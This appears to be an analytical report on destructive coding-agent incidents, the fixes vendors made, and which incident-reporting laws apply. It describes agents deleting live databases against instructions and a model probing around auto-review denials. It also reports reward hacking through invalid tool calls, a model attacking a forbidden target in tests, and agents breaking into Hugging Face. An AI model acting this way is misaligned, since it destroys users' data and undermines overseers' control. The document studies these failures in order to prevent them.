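Privacy terms still affect what a provider notices. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write a new final response to past conversations, to predict how it would behave in use. The ChatGPT conversations came only from people who allow their data to improve models, and the coding agent sessions came from OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI warns that the results may not transfer to outside customers, whose work differs. Such a sample could miss customers like a small company that keeps a hosting token in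 an unrelated file.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

A harness maker that trains its own model can skip most of these steps, since it already has the users, the traces and the weights. Cursor has done this with Composer, a coding model that it built on an open-source base. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the process runs as follows:

1. Cursor serves a version of Composer to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
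2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, such as whether they kept an edit or sent an unhappy follow-up.
3. Cursor adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests to catch anything that has become noticeably worse.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a controlled comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, follow-ups from dissatisfied users fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

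The loop also caused two failures. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by sending an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that editing was falling sharply and changed the reward.

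The second correction could make the agent more dangerous, even as every measure of user satisfaction improves, if the reward discourages questions before deletions as well as before harmless edits. Asking before a harmless edit wastes time, but the agent should ask before a deletion. Jackson and colleagues write that they want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but their published results don't include destructive actions.

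This kind of training is poorly suited to rare accidents. The signal is noisy and needs large batches, so one deleted database would be a single negative response among many ordinary ones. Cursor also tells users that it doesn't train on code from accounts in Privacy Mode, which was on by default for business customers, so the businesses with the most valuable databases probably contribute the least training data.

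PocketOS's agent ran Claude, and the loop changes only Composer, so PocketOS would not have benefited directly. Cursor also couldn't simply train Composer on Claude's transcripts, because Anthropic's commercial terms restrict using Claude to train competing models. A failure can lead quickly to training only when the customer uses the harness maker's own model.

### Repairing the harness automatically

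Software can also propose changes to a harness. *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent on a batch of tasks and gives the failed traces to a second model, GPT-5.5. This second model attributes each failure to the harness's planning, actions or memory, then uses an archive of earlier designs to write several revised harnesses. The system tests these on progressively larger sets of tasks and keeps the best. It then uses successful runs to train a small add-on to the agent's model, so that the model learns to work with the new harness.

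Each design gets three separate scores, averaged over $N$ tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,(q_i,\; -k_i,\; -d_i).$$

$q_i$ is the quality of the result on task $i$, $k_i$ is the number of tokens used and $d_i$ is the delay. The minus signs mean that a higher score is always better. On a set of film-database tasks, a small Qwen model succeeded 76% of the time after three rounds, compared with 64% for the best method that trained only the model. Changing both parts usually worked better than changing only one, although a training-only method did slightly better on one set of questions.

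HarnessForge's score has no term for damage, which is a serious gap if it is used to prevent accidents. An approval step takes time and uses tokens, so the search could discard it unless leaving it out lowers the score on the test tasks. HarnessForge also edits only planning, actions and memory, not the permission rules that would have mattered most at PocketOS. A company could add a damage term and permission rules, but it should not let the same automated process control whether its safeguards stay in place.

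### What changed after other incidents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has an interest in reporting a large number, but any short list of such cases is clearly only a selection.

Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025 after its user, Jason Lemkin, told it to change nothing. Replit wrote the harness and hosted the database. In December 2025, part of AWS went down after Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported that Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

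In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's live database, hosted by Supabase. Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, uses a temporary "shadow" database that it wipes and rebuilds, but Claude gave it the live database's address instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared entirely because the outdated files it rebuilt from didn't include them (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Backups and other copies saved much of the data. The loss became public six days after the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reported no new concerning alignment properties.

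Some failures blamed on agents have another explanation. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026), a Railway customer blamed Railway's AI agent for a missing database. Railway replied that the data was still there and that an outage had corrupted a log the database needed to start.

| Case | Who or what people blamed | Known change and timing | Similar failure involving the same vendor |
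|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin blamed Replit, whose chief executive called the deletion unacceptable | Replit began separating development and live databases within days | No later case established |
| Codex deleting and recreating files, 2025 | OpenAI blamed the model's response to failed edits | Limits on risky edits promised within a week; model left for later | Other file deletions in 2026 |
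| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | The Financial Times pointed to Kiro; Amazon blamed badly configured access | Amazon required peer review for access to live systems; exact timing unclear | The newspaper reported a second outage; Amazon disputed it |
| Codex on Windows, March 2026 | The user blamed the agent | None publicly linked | Home folders deleted in July |
| Railway volume, May 2026 | The customer blamed Railway's agent; Railway blamed its outage | Repair instructions after about a week, which the customer could not use | Two API deletions in April, with a different cause |
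| Codex home folders, July 2026 | OpenAI blamed a model mistake and missing safeguards | Prompt, permission and harness changes promised by 16 July | Earlier Codex deletions |
| Lemos's database, July 2026 | Lemos's complaint concerned GPT-5.6 Sol | No separate correction known | Other GPT-5.6 deletions that month |
| Supabase database, July 2026 | The agent blamed itself; Antipov mainly blamed its unrestricted access | The developer rebuilt the site; no vendor change known | PocketOS, with an earlier Claude model |

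The vendors that responded fastest owned the harness or the platform. Replit could separate its databases without waiting for a model provider, and OpenAI could add a check to Codex without waiting for a new model. But almost every change in the table is a promise or an announcement, and none of these vendors has published a test that recreates the original accident.

Whether the Codex failures recurred depends on how broadly one defines them. Deleting a file after a failed edit and deleting a home folder because of a misread variable have different immediate causes. But if the failure is defined as an agent irreversibly deleting something nobody asked it to delete, OpenAI's earlier corrections had not eliminated it.

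Another report involves more than one layer. A headline reposted by Borecraft, *Claude nukes a developer’s 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, suggests that an automatic switch to Opus 4.8 may have contributed to the loss. If so, the developer had not chosen the model that made the mistake.

### Which layer to fix first

Changes to the environment, such as adding an undo or restricting a token, work on every agent, including future ones. They don't depend on the model's judgement, so the environment is the best place to fix deletions made through an API. But many accidents happen on a user's own computer, where no hosting platform can intervene. An undo also can't recall a sent email or a leaked file.

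The harness covers that computer. Vaughan argues that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened with full access and no sandbox, and that none happened behind Codex's sandbox or approval settings. That is good evidence for leaving them on, though a count of how many people used each mode would make it stronger. But people turn these protections off to get their work done, as experienced Claude Code users often do with approvals. The agent may also try to get around a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an auto-review denial in 5% of runs, usually by sending a similar command again, while Astra never did.

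Only the model can tell a correct command from a serious mistake when both look identical to a permission check. For example, deleting virtual machine 5 is correct if the user asked for it, but not if the user named machine 1. A better model also improves every product that adopts it. However, a model's error rate is never known to be zero and can rise again in the next release, so a company that runs agents a million times a day can't rely on mistakes staying rare enough.

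The deployer has the easiest options, and no other company needs to cooperate. It can give the agent a test database, read-only access and a key that expires, and keep a backup where the agent can't reach it. Antipov recommends the first two, with read-only access as the default, along with manual approval before commands that change a database's structure. But this advice assumes that users know which permissions are dangerous. Crane didn't know what his token could do, and a developer could easily approve a Prisma command without realising that it wipes a "shadow" database. Teaching every deployer is also much slower than changing one default.

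For irreversible deletion, corrections to the environment and the harness should come first, because they can stop the damage even when the model is wrong. The model matters more for actions that are harmful only in context. The deployer should act immediately, whatever the others promise, because it could lose the data.

### Who pays for a fix

The company that can remove a cause most cheaply may lose very little when the failure happens. Suppose a hosting platform could spend $100,000 to add an undo feature that would prevent ten accidents a year, each costing customers $30,000. The feature would save $300,000 a year in total, but if the platform bears only 10% of the losses, through refunds and departing customers, it would save only $30,000 a year and lose money on the fix in the first year.

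More generally, let $c$ be the cost of the fix, $n$ the number of accidents it prevents, $L$ the loss from each and $s$ the share that falls on the company. The fix is worthwhile for everyone together when $nL > c$, but for the company only when

$$s\,nL > c.$$

In this invented example, the fix pays for itself within a year only if the platform bears more than a third of the losses.

Publicity can raise that share quickly. Railway didn't change its API after antjanlaban's loss, but did so within days of PocketOS's, which millions of people had read about. The change would presumably have taken about as much engineering work the first time, but the publicity made doing nothing more damaging to Railway.

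Model providers face weaker pressure from any single accident, because a deployer often blames the harness or the host. A model that keeps asking permission is also slower and more annoying, and customers notice this every day, whereas most of them never lose a database. OpenAI's move away from cautious prompts and Cursor's correction for excessive questions were both attempts to reduce these delays and interruptions.

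Protection can also depend on what the customer pays. During the Railway outage in May, Railway told a customer, siriuswitje, to make a backup before attempting a repair, but siriuswitje replied that the hobby plan didn't include backups. Charging for storage is reasonable, but it leaves the customers with the smallest budgets to bear the full loss when the platform could have reduced it.

Owning several layers helps because the company can't pass the problem to a supplier, but it still has an incentive to choose a convenient explanation. Amazon made and sold Kiro, ran the cloud and employed the engineers, and it attributed the outage to access settings rather than to Kiro. The settings may well have been a root cause, but Kiro's choice to delete the environment could have been another.

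### Turning an incident into a regression test

The Supabase accident would make a good test, because its mechanism is known and nobody needs the original data. A tester could build it like this:

1. Create a disposable database with 22 tables of invented records, and configure it to look like a live one. Add the outdated Prisma files.
2. Give the agent the original kind of task, such as reworking some web pages and repairing the database's structure. Don't mention deletion.
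3. Define failure by the state of the database. If any record is missing at the end, the run fails, even if the agent apologises or restores some of it.
4. Define success too. The agent must complete the repair, so that refusing to do anything doesn't count as a pass.
5. Run the original model and harness first. If they never cause the deletion, the test hasn't captured the failure.
6. Apply the correction and repeat the test under the same conditions. Run it again after every change to the model, the prompt, the harness or the permissions.

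Each layer also needs its own smaller test. The platform test checks that the platform refuses a reset from a read-only credential, and the harness test checks that the harness blocks the recorded Prisma command before it runs. Neither test needs a model, so both can run with every release. The full test measures whether the model still proposes the command, which matters to customers whose harness doesn't block it.

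Suppose the original agent wipes the database in 6 of 30 runs, and the corrected one in none of 30. If the true rate were still 20%, there would be only about a 0.1% chance of 30 clean runs, so the correction has almost certainly helped. But the test doesn't show that the failure is gone, because an agent with a true rate as high as 9.5% would still produce 30 clean runs one time in twenty.

The test should also include variations, such as a different database tool or a live database with a misleading name. OpenAI does something similar with factual errors reported by ChatGPT users, separately measuring whether a new model repeats the exact error and whether it makes any error. The equivalent for an agent would be to score separately whether it runs the same Prisma command and whether it destroys data in any way, because a model that improves only on the first score has memorised the incident.

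A model may also recognise that an environment is simulated and behave differently in it, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A database full of customers called "Test User" would be an obvious clue. OpenAI checked the realism of its own coding simulations by asking a model to pick the real run from a pair. The model chose the simulated run 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

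The tester should also keep some versions of the test out of training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with extremely hard hacking problems and an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating in Astra's training but had not trained it on this particular trap, so the result is better evidence of a general change than if it had. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted targets, and that a model that leaves both alone could still cross a different boundary.

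## Legal duties to keep records, report and inform suppliers

When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, no known law required Crane to tell Cursor, Cursor to tell Anthropic, or any of them to keep the trace. Several laws that have since taken effect, or soon will, require companies to keep records of AI failures and report them. Most of these reports go to a government office, which can fine a company or order it to change something but can't rewrite a harness or retrain a model itself. The few duties that send reports to a company that can make those fixes are more useful for preventing a repeat.

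### Who has duties under the EU AI Act, and from when

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the word "provider" for two kinds of company. A system provider releases a finished AI system under its own name. For a coding agent, this is usually the harness maker. A model provider releases a general-purpose model. In the PocketOS case, Cursor was the system provider, Anthropic the model provider and PocketOS the deployer. Railway had no role under the Act because it hosted the data the agent worked on but didn't supply the agent.

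Most of the Act's rules on records and reports cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A general coding agent normally doesn't fall into either category.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

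| Duty | Start date now | Did the July law move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs; deployers informing system providers; sharing information along the supply chain | 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports by system providers | 2 August 2026 | No, but the duty covers only high-risk systems |
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No |

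The duty to report serious incidents has formally taken effect, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have not. So on the most natural reading, nobody has to file such a report before December 2027. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July law did not change the duties of model providers.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard for high-risk systems as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

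The rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly or, eventually, if public authorities use it. Harness makers often release several versions a week, so someone will have to decide when a series of small changes amounts to a significant one.

### What a log must contain, and for how long

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The rule lists what the log must include only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use and the people who checked the result. The rule has no such list for a hiring agent, so the agent's maker could argue that the log need not contain the prompt, the credential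 the agent used or the name of whoever approved an action.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related criticism that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is inadequate for many high-risk uses, because serious failures often come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. The PocketOS case supports this, because a list of tool calls would not show whether anyone had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking.

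System providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Claude Code keeps session files for only 30 days by default, so a company that used it in a high-risk system would have to change the setting or copy the files elsewhere.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If a model provider only supplies the model inside another company's product, these rules don't require it to keep the text it receives, so zero data retention can continue. A deployer might also meet its duty by storing encrypted reasoning for six months without being able to read it.

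The July law lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models, order a company to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The power covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises, and an order that arrives after 30 days can't recover text the company has already deleted.

### The deployer tells the system provider first

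The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the Act's most direct way of informing a company that might fix a failure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report. It must also stop using a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk.

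Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the system provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report, which is sensible because OpenAI and Anthropic took a long time to understand their own failures.

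After reporting, the system provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An engineer who patches the only copy of a failed harness to test a theory could therefore break the law. The provider can avoid this by preserving the failed version, which it also needs for a regression test.

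Under Article 20 of the Act, a system provider that corrects a high-risk system because it doesn't comply with the Act must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This notice reaches other customers of the same harness, but not the makers of other harnesses that run the same model.

The Act has no matching rule that makes the system provider pass a deployer's report on to the model provider. The system provider is the right company to receive the report if the harness is at fault, but if the model is at fault, the report may not reach the model provider.

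### Information from the model provider to the harness maker

Article 53 already requires information to pass in the opposite direction. A model provider must give documentation of its model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. A known tendency to delete data seems to be a limitation worth documenting, although the Act doesn't mention that example.

A stronger duty will apply to high-risk systems. The system provider and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or service must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Since the provider must investigate serious incidents, its contract should give it a way to get evidence about the model. Most free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, but general-purpose models are not.

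A separate rule applies when one company turns another company's ordinary system into a high-risk one. The original provider must give that company technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not make its system high-risk. A harness maker could do this with a sentence in its terms of service, so the duty may not apply in many cases.

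The July law added fines for breaking either duty. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. Both duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules. Neither would have applied to Railway in any case, because it supplied PocketOS and had no contract to supply Cursor.

Under the July law, the supervisor also depends on who built the model. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities generally supervise the rest. Grok Build would normally come under the AI Office when running a Grok model, and under a national authority when running Claude. A user could therefore change the regulator by switching models, and reports about the same faulty harness could go to two different regulators.

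### Reports about the largest models

Providers of the most capable models have separate duties, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Systemic risk means risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The provider of such a model must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

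The EU's voluntary Code of Practice translates this phrase into specific deadlines. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names Anthropic and OpenAI among the signatories. A signatory must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

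The required contents are close to what someone investigating an agent failure would ask for. They include the chain of events, the model's role, the inputs and outputs that contributed, any safeguards that failed, a root cause analysis and related patterns, such as data on near misses. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the duties apply throughout a model's life and include corrective action as well as reporting.

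The Code also partly addresses the missing step between the harness maker and the model provider. Signatories should look for incidents in places such as news reports, social media and incident databases. Under that commitment, Anthropic could hardly ignore a post about Claude with millions of views, even if nobody forwarded it. Signatories should also tell users and companies that build on their models how to report an incident. Cursor would then know where to send a report about Claude, but the Code doesn't oblige Cursor to send it.

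Most of these duties depend on the definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague. A company that does not want to report an incident could therefore argue that the harm was not serious.

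### How the Commission has used its powers

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the law required a report in that case but may not cover similar incidents in future.

In a later case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident called "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's headline, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, presents this as a breach of the rules. But according to the article, the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may have had no duty to file one.

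In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) added that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers what happened. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. This exemption matters to the dispute because OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

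The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an agent that escapes from a laboratory. A broad exemption would be hard to defend on safety grounds, because it would excuse developers from reporting some failures that only they can see.

The Commission has since asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

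Those are good questions, and the last one is about what each company learned. But the answers go to the Commission, and there is no general duty to pass them on to other developers with the same problem. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

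### Flaws in a component under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the EU's security law for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
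|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a correction is available | Within a month |

The manufacturer files once, through a single online platform. The report goes to the computer emergency team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, except in special circumstances, to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. The emergency team shares the report with its counterparts wherever the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and any steps they can take.

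Under Article 13(6) of the CRA, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it directly to whoever makes or maintains the component, who can remove the cause. The manufacturer must also fix the problem in its own product and, if it has written a correction for the component, share the relevant code or documentation. Article 13(6) applies from 11 December 2027, along with most of the CRA, 15 months after the duty to inform governments begins.

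The component rule would probably not have required OpenAI to make its July report to JFrog, because OpenAI was running JFrog's software internally rather than selling a product that contained it.

It is unclear how well the rule fits an AI model. If a harness maker builds a model's weights into its product, the model looks like a component. But Claude runs on Anthropic's servers and products such as Cursor send requests to it, so a lawyer could argue that it is an outside service. The CRA also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition easily covers a model that obeys instructions hidden in an email, but it fits less well when a model uses a forgotten token with no attacker involved, even though that flaw could be just as destructive.

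### Evidence in a product liability case

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and its rules on evidence could require companies to disclose some of the records they now keep to themselves.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a family's photographs from a home computer, and the owner sues the harness maker. If the owner presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible and requests disclosure, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present complicated records in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

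The owner could also sue the model provider as the maker of a defective component. If both companies are liable, the owner can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. A harness maker that had to pay would have a strong reason to find out whether the model was at fault, and to keep the trace that could prove it.

The same rules give companies a reason to be careful about what they write down. A message in which an engineer admits that the harness ignored a warning could become evidence, as could a frank report to the model provider. The directive contains no general duty to keep transcripts, and a company can't hand over one it never kept. But when technical complexity makes the claimant's proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Deleting all logs is therefore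 risky too, because the company may have no evidence to rebut that presumption.

The directive covers people rather than companies, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. It therefore doesn't increase a supplier's share of the damage in losses like PocketOS's, or the supplier's incentive to pay for a fix. Where the directive does apply, the evidence goes to a court and the opposing party. Engineers at another company might see it only if that company is also in the case.

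In American lawsuits, a party can usually demand relevant documents from companies outside the case as well as from its opponent. Companies that reasonably expect to be sued must also preserve relevant records. A business with a large enough loss could use these rules to collect the trace of a failure from several layers of the stack, but only after someone starts or credibly threatens a lawsuit.

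### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained using more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

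A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent could delete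 thousands of small companies' databases without meeting any of these conditions.

New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but allows only 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

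Both laws put the reporting duty on the model's developer, which already knows about the incident by the time it has to report. Neither requires it to warn harness makers or deployers. California also accepts reports from the public, and will publish anonymous summaries from 2027. The summaries could alert other companies to a pattern, but they probably won't include the detail an engineer needs. Several bills in Congress would create a federal regulator for frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

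### The PocketOS facts under each law

The table shows which duties would apply if the deletion happened within each law's territory and after its start date. Of these duties, only California's and the one on model providers under the AI Act had begun by 24 April 2026.

| Law | Would it apply? | Who would report or disclose | To whom | Would this inform Anthropic or Cursor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
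| AI Act, high-risk systems | No. Managing car rentals is not a high-risk use. | If it were: PocketOS, then Cursor | PocketOS to Cursor, then to the authority; Cursor to the authority | Cursor, yes. Anthropic, only if a contract or Cursor's own choice led to a report. |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Probably not. The harm to property would have to be serious, and Railway recovered the data. | Anthropic | AI Office | Anthropic would already know. No duty to tell Cursor. |
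| CRA, reports to governments | Doubtful. No attacker exploited a flaw, though someone could argue that a severe security incident occurred. | Cursor, for its own product | National emergency team, EU agency and affected users | Not Anthropic |
| CRA, flaws in components | Doubtful. Claude may not be a component, and its use of the token may not be a vulnerability. | Cursor, if it identified the flaw | Anthropic | Yes, directly |
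| Product Liability Directive | No. PocketOS is a company and lost business data. | Any company sued, on a court's order | The claimant and the court | Only a company in the case |
| California's SB 53 | No. There was no death or injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. | Anthropic | Office of Emergency Services | Anthropic would already know. No duty to tell Cursor. |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons | Anthropic | Department of Financial Services | Anthropic would already know. No duty to tell Cursor. |

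None of these laws clearly requires anyone to report the PocketOS deletion. The timing of the recovery affects the closest case under the AI Act. The day after the deletion, the harm to property might well have seemed serious. But a model provider with 15 days to report could have waited, learned of the recovery and concluded that it had nothing to file, although the recovery didn't change what the model had done.

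Railway has no reporting duty in any row of the table. The CRA covers software products and the remote services that belong to them. Most independent cloud services fall instead under NIS2, a separate EU cybersecurity law under which incident reports also go to authorities.

Suppose that in 2028 a company in the EU uses an agent to sort job applications, and the agent wipes the only copy of the applicants' files. If that counts as a serious incident, the employer must immediately tell the system provider, which has at most 15 days to report it to the authorities. Both must keep their logs for six months, and the system provider must investigate. If the investigation suggests that the model caused the failure, the system provider's contract with the model provider should entitle it to technical help. The model provider would then learn of the failure through the request for help, since the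 Act doesn't require anyone to warn it.

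## Setting up a shared reporting arrangement

Under AI laws, most failure reports go to governments, and few go to a company that could remove the cause. In aviation and medicine, operators have long had to report to manufacturers as well. Those systems have prevented harm, but they have also failed in ways that a reporting arrangement for agents could repeat.

### From an airline to the aircraft's designer

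The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.GEN.160 Occurrence reporting* requires an airline that finds a defect that has endangered an aircraft, or may have, to report it to the regulator and to the organisation responsible for the aircraft's design, normally within 72 hours. The rule also covers some kinds of inaccurate or ambiguous information from the designer. A close equivalent would be Railway's API documentation, which still described volume deletion as permanent after Railway had made it reversible.

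The CAA's *21.A.3A Reporting system* requires the designer to have a system for collecting, investigating and analysing these reports. According to the CAA's guidance, *AMC1 21.A.3A(a) Failures, malfunctions and defects*, that system should spot adverse trends, find root causes and determine any correction, and near misses count as events. Operators should share reports with the designer so that it can send instructions to everyone who owns or flies the same type of aircraft, according to the CAA's *AMC2 CAMO.A.160 Occurrence reporting*.

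In the United States, the designer must report certain failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. The rule, as reproduced by ARSA (2023), a trade body for aircraft repair businesses, requires only three details, where available: which product failed, which system was involved and what kind of failure it was. This short list is worth copying because a company that must explain a failure before reporting it will report late.

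One engine fault shows how the system works over time. In August 2016, an engine fan blade broke on a Southwest Airlines flight, which landed safely. The engine's maker, CFM, investigated and recommended that airlines check similar blades with ultrasound. A year after the failure, the FAA proposed making the checks compulsory. It had not finished the rule when a blade broke on another Southwest flight on 17 April 2018 and a passenger died. Three days later, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey to keep flying the aircraft. It gave them 20 days to inspect the most heavily used blades. Later inspections found cracked blades in other engines before those blades broke.

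The first report had gone to the right company, which had identified a useful check, but for 20 months nothing required every airline to do it.

Some faults are never reported. Under-reporting is the most significant compliance gap at aircraft maintenance firms, according to *145.A.60 — Occurrence reporting*, a guide from the training company Sofema. Staff may not realise a fault is reportable, or may expect to be blamed for it.

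### From a hospital to the device's manufacturer

American hospitals have 10 working days to report a death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. The report goes to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A report of a serious injury goes only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the hospital doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer must investigate, and normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, but only five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent a serious danger to the public.

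Duodenoscopes are flexible tubes with a camera that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine. In the early 2010s, some spread dangerous infections even though hospitals had cleaned them as instructed, because bacteria survived in a small moving part at the tip. Several hospitals investigated their own outbreaks. But a Senate inquiry found that hospitals had often failed to send the required reports, and Olympus, the largest manufacturer, later pleaded guilty to not filing reports the FDA required. Olympus recalled its main model in January 2016 to replace the part. Later tests still found harmful bacteria on some cleaned scopes, and the FDA began recommending designs with disposable parts.

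The reports eventually led to a correction in every scope of that model, but during each delay, other hospitals kept using a device that somebody already had reason to distrust. The correction also needed testing after it was in use.

In 1986, congressional auditors estimated that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Congress made hospital reporting compulsory in 1990, but a quarter-century later FDA inspectors were still finding hospitals that had not reported serious cases. Hospitals also don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so many near misses never reach the FDA.

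### What does not carry over to agents

An aircraft type has a designer that is responsible for the whole aircraft, including parts that other companies make, but nobody has that role for a coding agent. Nobody, including Anthropic, designed the combination of Claude, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS's token. If a rule told deployers to "report to the designer", they still wouldn't know where to send the report.

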